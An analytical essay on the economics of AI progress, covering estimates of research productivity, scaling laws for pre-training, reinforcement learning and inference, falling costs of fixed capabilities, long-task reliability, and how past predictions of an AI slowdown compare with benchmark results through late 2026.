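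The other estimates differ partly because there are two ways to measure efficiency. One is to choose a test and a passing score, then record how the compute needed to reach that score falls over time, as Hernandez and Brown did for image recognition. This is direct, but the result depends on the test. The other is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems and estimate how much of their improvement compute does not explain. This gives an average but requires simplifying assumptions about how compute affects performance. Erdil and colleagues consider both approaches less than completely satisfactory but better than having no information. They point out that the compute needed to pass a narrow test may fall sharply while there is less progress on a broader one.

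A single number may be a poor measure of efficiency gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gain appears only at large scale, so the same new method can be worth a lot to a company with a huge data centre and very little to a university. This also makes efficiency hard to separate from compute. When companies build larger models, they can benefit more from methods that researchers found years earlier, and this might appear in a statistical model as new algorithmic progress.

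Data quality causes a similar difficulty. If a company pays experts to write better training examples, its next model may reach the same score with less compute. This can be defined as either an algorithmic advance or another purchased input, and the choice changes both measured progress and measured research effort.

### What the data can say about r

The simplest way to estimate r, which Erdil and colleagues call the naive method, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The table applies this method to the estimates for language models, assuming that inputs grow two- to fourfold a year. That range covers the figures for staff and compute spending at the leading companies.

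| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if inputs double each year | r if inputs triple | r if inputs quadruple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-fold (no progress) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50-fold | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

Even without the extremes, r could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.6. This range is rough, and Erdil and colleagues recommend the naive method only for back-of-the-envelope estimates. The method works best when inputs and efficiency have both grown steadily for a long time. It can mislead when λ is small, meaning that extra inputs contribute little. A field may then improve mostly through work that would have happened anyway, while the naive method attributes the improvement to the added inputs.

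More sophisticated methods need better data. The idea production function has three unknowns, so estimating it takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and more to account for random variation. Erdil and colleagues discuss the problem using Stockfish, a free chess program with a detailed public record of improvements between 2013 and 2024. Its efficiency mostly rose in small steps, but jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network. A model that assumes smooth progress can give biased estimates after such a jump. They therefore propose models that allow sudden jumps, and others that combine limited data with prior assumptions.

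But these models also have to assume whether researchers' luck is related. Two researchers working at the same time might succeed or fail independently, or a good year for one might be a good year for both. Erdil and colleagues found that the choice of assumption substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r.

Even for Stockfish, it is unclear whether to count only the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world who researches game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, as Intel's research did in 1971. In AI, counting only OpenAI's researchers gives very fast input growth and a low r, while counting everyone whose published work OpenAI could use would probably give slower growth and a higher r.

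Several other errors are likely, and they bias estimates of r in different directions. If companies bid up salaries, spending rises faster than the amount of research it buys, so an estimate based on spending makes r look too low. An estimate based on headcount has the same problem if companies hire less able researchers as the field expands. Leaving out the compute used for experiments can make r look too high, because some of the progress came from the extra chips. Counting gains that depend on ever larger models can also make r look too high, if r is meant to describe what researchers could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

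The data are more informative about the simpler question of whether research productivity has fallen. Suppose staff at the leading companies doubled each year for two years, the low end of the estimates, and efficiency was growing threefold a year at the start. With four times the staff, constant research productivity would require efficiency to grow four times as fast, which compounds to 81-fold a year (3⁴). Even the top of Ho and colleagues' range is lower. Staff totals include people who do no research, but spending on compute grew faster than staff. By Bloom and colleagues' definition, AI research has almost certainly become less productive.

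That does not prove that the research itself has become harder. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because new researchers often duplicate one another's work, four times the staff would only double the rate of progress. Efficiency would then need to grow ninefold a year to show that ideas were no harder to find, which is well within the range of current estimates. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews that pooled earlier estimates. Neves and Sequeira (2018) found only weak decreasing returns as the stock of ideas grows, while Sequeira and Neves (2020) found fairly strong decreasing returns to adding research inputs. Neither review was about AI, but together they make crowding among researchers a serious alternative to the view that the easy discoveries have already been made.

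AI companies could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing how many people work on algorithms, how much compute their experiments use, and how much compute each new method saves at several model sizes. They generally treat all three as trade secrets. Until they release such data, 0.8 and 2 are both reasonable estimates of r.

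## How much improvement does more compute buy?

A company can improve its models by using known methods to train a larger one on more text with more chips. The returns to this are much better documented than the returns to research, because developers can train a series of models that differ only in scale and record how well each one does.

### Error falls as a power of compute

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's error to its compute, size or data. For language models the error is usually the loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. The loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a small power of training compute, C:

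**loss = k × C^(−0.05)**

The constant k depends on the units. To halve the loss, C^0.05 has to double, so compute has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. This result is very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 0.057, another figure from the same study, the factor would be about 190,000.

Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute could bring the loss to zero. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a later law that includes a floor. It comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on balancing model size against training text, which researchers know as Chinchilla:

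**loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7**

Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.155)). The table applies the formula to a series of models, each using 100 times as much compute as the one before.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.59 | 2.29 | – |
| 10^23 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 0.30 |
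| 10^25 | 0.14 | 1.84 | 0.15 |
| 10^27 | 0.07 | 1.77 | 0.07 |

The factor of a million is for halving the whole loss, while the factor of 90 is for halving only the part that a model can remove. Under the second law, a model that starts at a loss of 2.29 could never halve its whole loss, because half of 2.29 is below the floor. Returns to compute decrease under both laws. This is separate from research getting harder, because the methods stay the same.

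### Is this a poor return?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and asks what it takes to increase it. Under the 2020 scaling law, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the training data as the 11th, and the size of the model as the 13th. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a fixed power of its size, but they rarely have powers above 3 in mind. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Both were noticeably better than the model before, but Ord points out that in most areas of life people would expect a noticeable improvement from 70 times the resources.

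He also thinks the usual charts make it hard to see how poor the return is. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, with a chart in which the score on a mathematics test rises in a nearly straight line as compute increases. But the compute axis is logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies compute by ten. If one gain of ten points costs $1 million on such a chart, the next might cost $10 million and the one after $100 million. In the 2020 charts both axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI cropped them so that each line runs from one corner to the other. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing from the slope without checking the numbers on the axes.

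Ord is probably too pessimistic in arguing that better algorithms don't solve this problem. He says they divide the compute needed by a constant, about three each year, and leave the exponent unchanged. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that many algorithmic gains have been found to grow with scale, which implies that better methods increase the exponent. If the Chinchilla exponent rose even slightly, from 0.155 to 0.2, halving the removable error would take 32 times the compute instead of 90.

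Ord accepts that scaling can be a good investment even if its technical returns are poor. AI companies started with small budgets, so they could increase their spending thousands of times over before it became unaffordable, and the possible reward was a system that could do more than half of all human work. Profits might also grow much faster than accuracy. But he rejects the use of scaling laws as evidence that scaling is efficient. He thinks they prove it is inefficient but very predictable.

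### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

These scaling laws describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection. Since 2024, companies have also put much more compute into reinforcement learning and inference. In the reinforcement learning used for reasoning models, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. At inference, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which makes each answer more expensive.

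Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated the returns to inference compute and reinforcement learning compute from the o1 charts, which show scores on AIME, a competition for elite high-school mathematicians. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute therefore added about half as many points, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take about 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's chart for the next model, o3, is roughly consistent with this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

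Ord then compared this with pre-training, where each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that the same gain requires increasing inference compute about 1,000-fold. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, one more jump of that size would require a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. One reason may be that the model learns little from each attempt. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give it feedback only once after thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

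Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies had used so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point. Another millionfold increase would require a million new data centres the size of xAI's, which had 200,000 chips, and five years of the world's electricity. Ord concluded that companies might manage one more cheap tenfold increase beyond GPT-5.

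The best reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which argues that the data are too thin for such a strong conclusion. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to infer the range from a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study, at much smaller scales, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in compute needed for the same improvement, so Ord's factor of 10,000 would become 100 and his factor of a million would become 1,000. OpenAI also had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of its costs, so o1 may be a poor guide to what later methods can do.

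Ord's estimates describe the early methods better than any permanent limit. His argument about cost shares is stronger because it doesn't depend on the exact slope. A company can multiply a small part of its budget many times at little expense, but only once. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expects companies to keep scaling all three uses of compute, but thinks this will contribute perhaps half as much to progress as before. He says someone may find a new use for compute that scales better. He also warns that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills with checkable answers, so benchmarks may now overstate progress in other skills.

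### A fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Companies pay to train a model once and can spread that cost over all their customers, but they pay for inference every time the model answers. According to Ord, the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than the models they started from, but reached their best results by writing about 30 times as many tokens. If most progress now comes from longer reasoning, each improvement could make every use more expensive.

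Epoch AI agrees that the first users pay heavily but doubts that the cost stays high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given AI capability falls five- to tenfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

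*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates more systematically how quickly the price of achieving a fixed score fell among the models that offered the best value at the time. It combines the number of tokens that models used on three tests with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
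| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software estimate rests on only 13 observations and is compatible with no fall. Prices also fell at very different rates for different levels of ability. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold.

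Part of the fall came from competition and better chips. To remove these effects, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because anyone can run them, and divided out the improvement in hardware. This left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms, close to the usual estimate for pre-training. Tadepalli gives this figure half the weight in his own estimate of progress in efficiency, because the cost of running AI matters most for his purposes. But the figure depends on counting only the best-value models. When every open-weight model is included, the estimated gain on the science test disappears. Many developers may have been aiming for something else, such as speed, but this result still makes the threefold estimate less secure than its agreement with other figures suggests.

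Over the same period, running the best available model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score requires a hundred times more of it, the record score costs ten times as much as before.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about half of the measured progress on the science test to higher spending on inference. They found that the best-value models' scores improved only about half as fast once they held the cost of the test fixed. The same adjustment did not change the trend for the seven models that set records, though seven models are too few to settle the matter. The effect was also much smaller for mathematics and software. Some recent progress has clearly come from spending more per answer, but the share probably varies a great deal between tasks.

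Higher costs can also mean that AI is doing bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this point in reply to Ord. Suppose one model does an hour of a person's work for $10, and its successor does ten hours' work for $100. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but if the person charges $100 an hour, both models cost a tenth as much as the person. Ord's concern applies only if AI's cost is rising as a fraction of the human cost.

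Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that most progress in 2025 did not require this fraction to rise. This is a judgement, and the charts illustrating it use invented data. One way to test it would be to compare how quickly task costs and task lengths double. Ord tried a similar test with data from METR, which measures time horizons, but found only weak evidence of a noisy trend.

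### Error is not value

Customers pay for finished work rather than for low error rates, and a small fall in error can greatly increase the amount of work that AI finishes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show why with a simple model. Suppose a task consists of n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins everything. The chance of completing the task is p^n. Setting this to one half gives the longest task that the model completes half the time:

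**n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)**

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to a benchmark score, but it would make the longest task AI can complete ten times longer. If customers pay according to how much human time AI saves, that improvement could be worth far more than the large gains before it.

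Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of a set of common words. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This required no planning or outside knowledge, so any mistake came from carrying out the instructions. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best of these models, which answered without reasoning first, was getting fewer than half of its totals right. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones, although a test of the first turn alone would have shown almost no difference.

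"The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" tested leading models of 2025 on lists of words, each of which stood for a number. It reports the longest list that each model could add up correctly in one go at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step is independent and equally likely to succeed, these results correspond to success rates per step of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. Most tests would not detect such small differences.

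Returns to compute still decrease. In the formula, halving the error rate doubles task length, as Fogelson and colleagues also note. But if errors per step follow the Chinchilla law, each halving takes about 90 times the compute, so task length would grow as compute to the power 0.155. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, task length then also grows by a constant, though smaller, factor, while a benchmark score flattens as it nears 100%. A slowdown on short tests therefore need not mean that task length is growing more slowly.

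Task lengths have grown much faster than this calculation predicts. Ord cites estimates that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.155, task length would then grow about 1.5-fold a year, but measured time horizons have doubled every four to seven months, or grown roughly three- to eightfold a year. An exponent between about 0.5 and 0.8 would fit better. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the Chinchilla law doesn't cover, may explain much of the difference. Even with an exponent of 0.8, doubling effective compute would less than double task length.

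### When the failure rate is not constant

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to fail and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that the first assumption was wrong for models that answered without reasoning. When they inserted errors into a model's earlier answers, it made more errors later, apparently because it had learned to continue text in the same style. The formula is therefore too optimistic about how these models do on long tasks. Larger models had the same problem, but training models to reason before answering removed it, even when all their earlier answers were wrong.

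The second assumption usually makes the formula too pessimistic. A programmer who makes a mistake can run the program, see that it fails and fix it, and AI systems can increasingly do the same. The running-total task was also much simpler than real work, which may have several correct plans and many ways to go wrong. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

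Ord had proposed a similar model for AI agents, in which the chance of failure is the same for each minute the task would take a person. If he is right, a model that completes 70-minute tasks half the time can complete only one-minute tasks 99% of the time. This matters commercially because many customers can't use a system that fails half the time. But Ord reports in the discussion thread that a later analysis by Gus Hamilton shows fairly convincingly that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. If so, the model in this example would reach 99% reliability only on tasks even shorter than one minute. Hamilton's estimates of the task length that AI can complete with 99% reliability differ from METR's by a factor of 20, and the data do little to show which are closer to the truth. A rapid rise in the length of task that AI completes half the time is therefore weak evidence about work that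 requires near-perfect reliability.

### Will smaller models catch up?

Decreasing returns to compute could also erode the advantage of the companies that spend the most. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Gundlach and colleagues, compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 but increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better chips and algorithms. With the paper's figures, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years. After ten years, the larger developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much, but the gap has shrunk to about 0.09 because both models are approaching the same minimum loss.

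The evidence they had in 2025 was mixed. On a broad test of knowledge, models priced at 50 cents to a dollar per million tokens had been catching up with the best models at any price. When they compared models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. They were also unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things not in human text and so may have no such floor.

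Fogelson and colleagues, some of whom worked on the earlier paper, later showed that its conclusion depends on how one measures capability. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the small developer eventually catches up. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is compute. Squaring C adds only a fixed amount to log log C, and time horizons grow much faster than that. A small developer's models could therefore become nearly as reliable as the largest developer's on one-hour tasks while falling further behind in the length of the tasks they can do.

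The strongest chess programs keep improving as they receive more compute, but a cheap phone can already beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a bigger computer. Similarly, a company that uses AI to sort invoices may soon need only a small model, while one that wants to hand over whole software projects could keep benefiting from larger ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a similar division if compute becomes scarce. Access to the best models would cost more, while everyday users would move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

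Fogelson and colleagues argue that where capability has a useful maximum, spending more than everyone else brings only a temporary lead, and competitors can later offer much the same thing for far less. Where it has no maximum, the lead can last as long as the spending keeps growing. Even with a maximum, the biggest spender may keep some of its lead, because a tiny advantage may be enough to win a contract that goes only to the best model, and because a company can keep its algorithms secret from smaller rivals. Either way, the return on compute depends as much on what customers will pay for the next improvement as on the exponent in a scaling law, and scaling laws don't measure willingness to pay.

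## Has AI progress slowed when people predicted it would?

People have predicted an AI slowdown many times since deep learning took off, and several of the best-known predictions are now old enough to check. Most of these were based on a real limit, such as an unsustainable rate of compute growth or a training method that was running out of easy gains. But capabilities kept improving, and since 2024 they have improved faster than before.

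### Two forecasts that compute would become unaffordable

In 2018, researchers at OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012, or growing more than tenfold a year. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long this growth would remain affordable. The price of computing was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He estimated that the largest experiment so far, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million. At that rate, a single experiment would use up the entire research budget of one of the largest technology companies, around $20 billion, between early 2022 and early 2023. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP could continue the trend for another year or so. Even if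 specialised chips made computing a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last at most ten years.

Carey was right that the trend would end, but it ended too early to test his reasoning. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, an online post, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required an experiment about 100 times larger than GPT-3, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. That was far below Carey's $20 billion ceiling, so companies stopped following the trend long before they ran out of money. He had allowed for this by calling his figures upper bounds. OpenAI's Greg Brockman made a less accurate prediction, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five more years.

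The original trend may also have partly reflected which models OpenAI chose. A later analysis, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. Either covering more years or treating the very largest models as a separate group was enough to explain the difference from OpenAI's estimate.

Lohn and Musser (2022) extrapolated OpenAI's trend in *AI and Compute*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They calculated that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, training one leading model would cost more than American GDP by June 2026. Even if the computing that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the date would only move to May 2027. The supply of chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 a single model would need every graphics processor in every data centre for three years.

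June 2026 passed without such a model, as they expected. They also correctly predicted that compute growth would slow rather than stop abruptly. Compute would have grown about 18,000-fold in four years at the old rate, compared with 625-fold at fivefold a year, which is close to what frontier developers have managed.

The CSET report was much less accurate about what would replace compute as the main source of progress. It expected future progress to come far more from efficient algorithms and hardware than from large increases in compute. It suggested that GPT-4 was slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned from training bigger models to adapting GPT-3 for products. GPT-4 came out 14 months after the report, trained with 70 to 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, depending on the estimate. When an exponential trend can't be sustained, a slower exponential trend can still follow it.

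### Orion and the "wall" of November 2024

The next prediction was about capabilities. In November 2024, TIME summarised news reports that leading AI companies were getting diminishing returns from larger models. OpenAI's next big model, known internally as Orion, had failed to meet expectations in the company's own tests. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and once a strong believer in scaling, said the gains from bigger models had plateaued. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, said the companies had "hit a wall" and seemed stuck.

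Nearly everyone involved had a reason to prefer one answer. Sutskever's new company had less computing power than its rivals, so it would benefit if scale mattered less. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, needed investors to believe that scaling still worked, and his company said it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Both sides could have been partly right, because those laws predict a model's loss, not whether it will impress users. After conversations at OpenAI and Anthropic, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, thought people there had expected too much, such as a model that could already write a PhD thesis.

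OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6 on Epoch AI's index, a substantial gain of about 8 points over the company's previous non-reasoning model. But o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier, had already scored 142.7. According to TIME, people at OpenAI reportedly called the preview version of o1 "GPT-4o with reasoning", which suggests it was about the size of GPT-4. So OpenAI had gained more by teaching an existing model to reason than by building a much bigger one.

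Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison, because the reasoning model R1 was made from the same base as the ordinary model V3. V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024, and R1 scored 139.7 less than a month later. Reasoning training therefore added more than 6 points without a larger base model, although the scores have margins of error of a few points either way.

The pessimists were right that the gains from just making models bigger had become disappointing. Among models that answer without reasoning first, the best score rose by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. But Marcus was wrong to conclude from the limits of this one method that the whole field was stuck. When he said so, the best released model was o1-mini, which scored 136.6. By the following April, OpenAI's o3 had reached 147.1.

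Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave TIME the forecast that holds up best. He said that every tenfold increase in scale requires new innovations, so scaling alone might not be enough, but AI progress overall need not slow. This is only partly reassuring, because steady progress then depends on someone finding the next innovation in time. When the old method faltered in 2024, its replacement, giving models longer to think, was already on the market. Epoch AI had described the idea in July 2023, so it did not greatly surprise specialists, but the next replacement may not arrive as promptly.

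### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after more than two years of anticipation, and many reviewers found it underwhelming. Some took it as confirmation that progress was stalling.

Part of the disappointment came from the timing of releases. When a company releases a model every few months, each one looks like a small step even if the overall pace is unchanged. GPT-5 scored 24 points above the original GPT-4, which had scored 13 points above GPT-3.5. But customers had already seen most of that improvement in o1 and o3, and GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, released two months earlier.

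Progress also slowed briefly. Between o3 in April and GPT-5 Pro in October, the best score rose from 147.1 to 150.3, which is about 7 points a year, or half the usual pace. The margins of error are wide enough that the true gain over those months could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 7 points, so nobody could have told a slowdown from noise at the time. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1, which put the index back on its trend.

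A few months of flat scores are therefore poor evidence of a stall, and even the flat year after GPT-4 did not turn into one. Detecting a slowdown with much confidence would take at least a year of data, and investors may react before then.

### Zitron's claim that AI is slowing down

Zitron (2026) published *AI Is Slowing Down* on 8 June. The next day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which set a new record on Epoch AI's index, so the title was badly timed as a claim about capabilities.

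But Ed Zitron, a technology writer and prominent critic of the AI industry, begins with a financial argument. He says AI needs $3 trillion or more in revenue by the end of 2030 to sustain itself, and that companies will struggle to borrow enough for the data centres they have planned. Benchmark scores can't refute this, just as they couldn't settle the economist Robin Hanson's 2016 prediction that the AI boom would bust. The 2030 deadline is also still four years away. Zitron miscalculates the cost of the planned data centres. At $80 billion to $100 billion a gigawatt, 190 gigawatts would cost $15 trillion to $19 trillion, not the $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion he gives. The correct total would strengthen his argument if companies really intend to build everything they have announced.

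### What the measurements show

The index has risen especially quickly since late 2025. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1*, in a version dated 1 December 2026, gives that model a score of 151, the same as GPT-5 Pro from October 2025, and lists the best score among 247 models as 173. That is a gain of 22 points in about 14 months, or roughly 19 a year. The pace may not stay above the trend of 14 points a year, partly because the period starts at the end of the 2025 lull. Epoch AI also recalculates every score when new results arrive, which can shift older models by a point or so. Still, these figures show no sign of a slowdown.

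The same page shows how much scores on individual tests have changed. The table lists the best score any model achieved on each test, so the scores may come from different models.

| Test | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 18% | 96% |
| Mystery Game Puzzles | 19% | 95% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 48% | 94% |
| Chess Puzzles | 42% | 83% |
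| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist academic questions) | 24% | 55% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 68% | 83% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88% | 97% |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the progress, because GPT-5.1 was not the best model of its time on every test. GPT-5 Pro had already scored 32% on Humanity's Last Exam and 48% on the chess puzzles. The gain on GPQA Diamond looks small only because scores were already close to the maximum.

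Some tests have gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a year. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 then scored 88%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% for the model OpenAI released in September.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, are harder to interpret. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, and OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI used its own harness, the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. This harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard harness, the model scored 62.7%. Even that is a large gain in six months, but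 more than a third of the reported score depends on software outside the model.

Models released since then have improved further. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 5 points above GPT-6 Astra on a separate combined index. This put GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, and behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a test of long programming tasks, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1.

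Time horizons have also grown rapidly, but they have become hard to measure. GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate was about three and a half hours. In March 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that its horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and long tasks are expensive to write and to time with human experts. The lack of a higher estimate is therefore due to the limits of the test and is not evidence of a plateau.

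Epoch AI's index can serve as a rough substitute, because when it launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, near the fast end of other estimates. If that relationship still holds, the 23 points gained since GPT-5 would make the time horizon about 24 times longer, or more than 80 hours. Nobody has tests that could check this estimate, but past trends in the two measures are similar. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, six months after the index accelerated.

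### High scores and ordinary work

All of these measures may overstate progress, because developers can train models to do well on the kinds of task in benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index has this problem. Epoch AI requires at least four test results for each model and runs many tests itself. This prevents companies from reporting only their best results, but it can't determine whether the skills carry over to ordinary work.

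In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of its employees. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. The AI writer Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that early users were mostly unhappy with it.

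These results show a gap between test scores and useful work at one point in time, but not whether progress in useful work has slowed. Last year's models might have done much worse on the same tasks. To show a slowdown, researchers would have to repeat such tests on successive models and find that the improvements were shrinking.

### Output beside input

To see whether returns have decreased, we need to compare the index with the inputs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Five is about 2^2.3, so compute doubles 2.3 times a year. Dividing the yearly gain in the index by this number gives:

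**14 points ÷ 2.3 doublings ≈ 6 points per doubling of compute**

This attributes all the progress to compute, including whatever came from better algorithms and data, so the true return to compute alone must be lower.

A constant gain per doubling still means decreasing returns, because each doubling takes twice as much extra compute as the last. The table starts with one unit of compute and continues the trend for four years.

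| Year | Compute used | Compute added that year | Points gained | Points per unit added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 625 | 500 | 14 | 0.03 |

Progress is perfectly steady in the fourth column, but the return on each additional unit of compute falls by four fifths every year. AI Impacts pointed to a similar pattern in medicine when it responded to OpenAI's 2018 figures. Drug companies have produced new drugs at a steady rate while their research spending grew exponentially, which is known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). Steady AI progress is therefore not evidence against decreasing returns as long as the inputs keep multiplying.

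However, the result depends on the unit of output. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 5 index points, so a gain of 14 points a year means that task length doubles 2.8 times a year while compute doubles 2.3 times. On that scale, returns appear to be increasing. This changes if better algorithms also count as an input. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 3.9 doublings, and each of those doublings makes tasks only about 1.6 times longer. Returns then decrease on both scales, though far more gently in task length than in index points.

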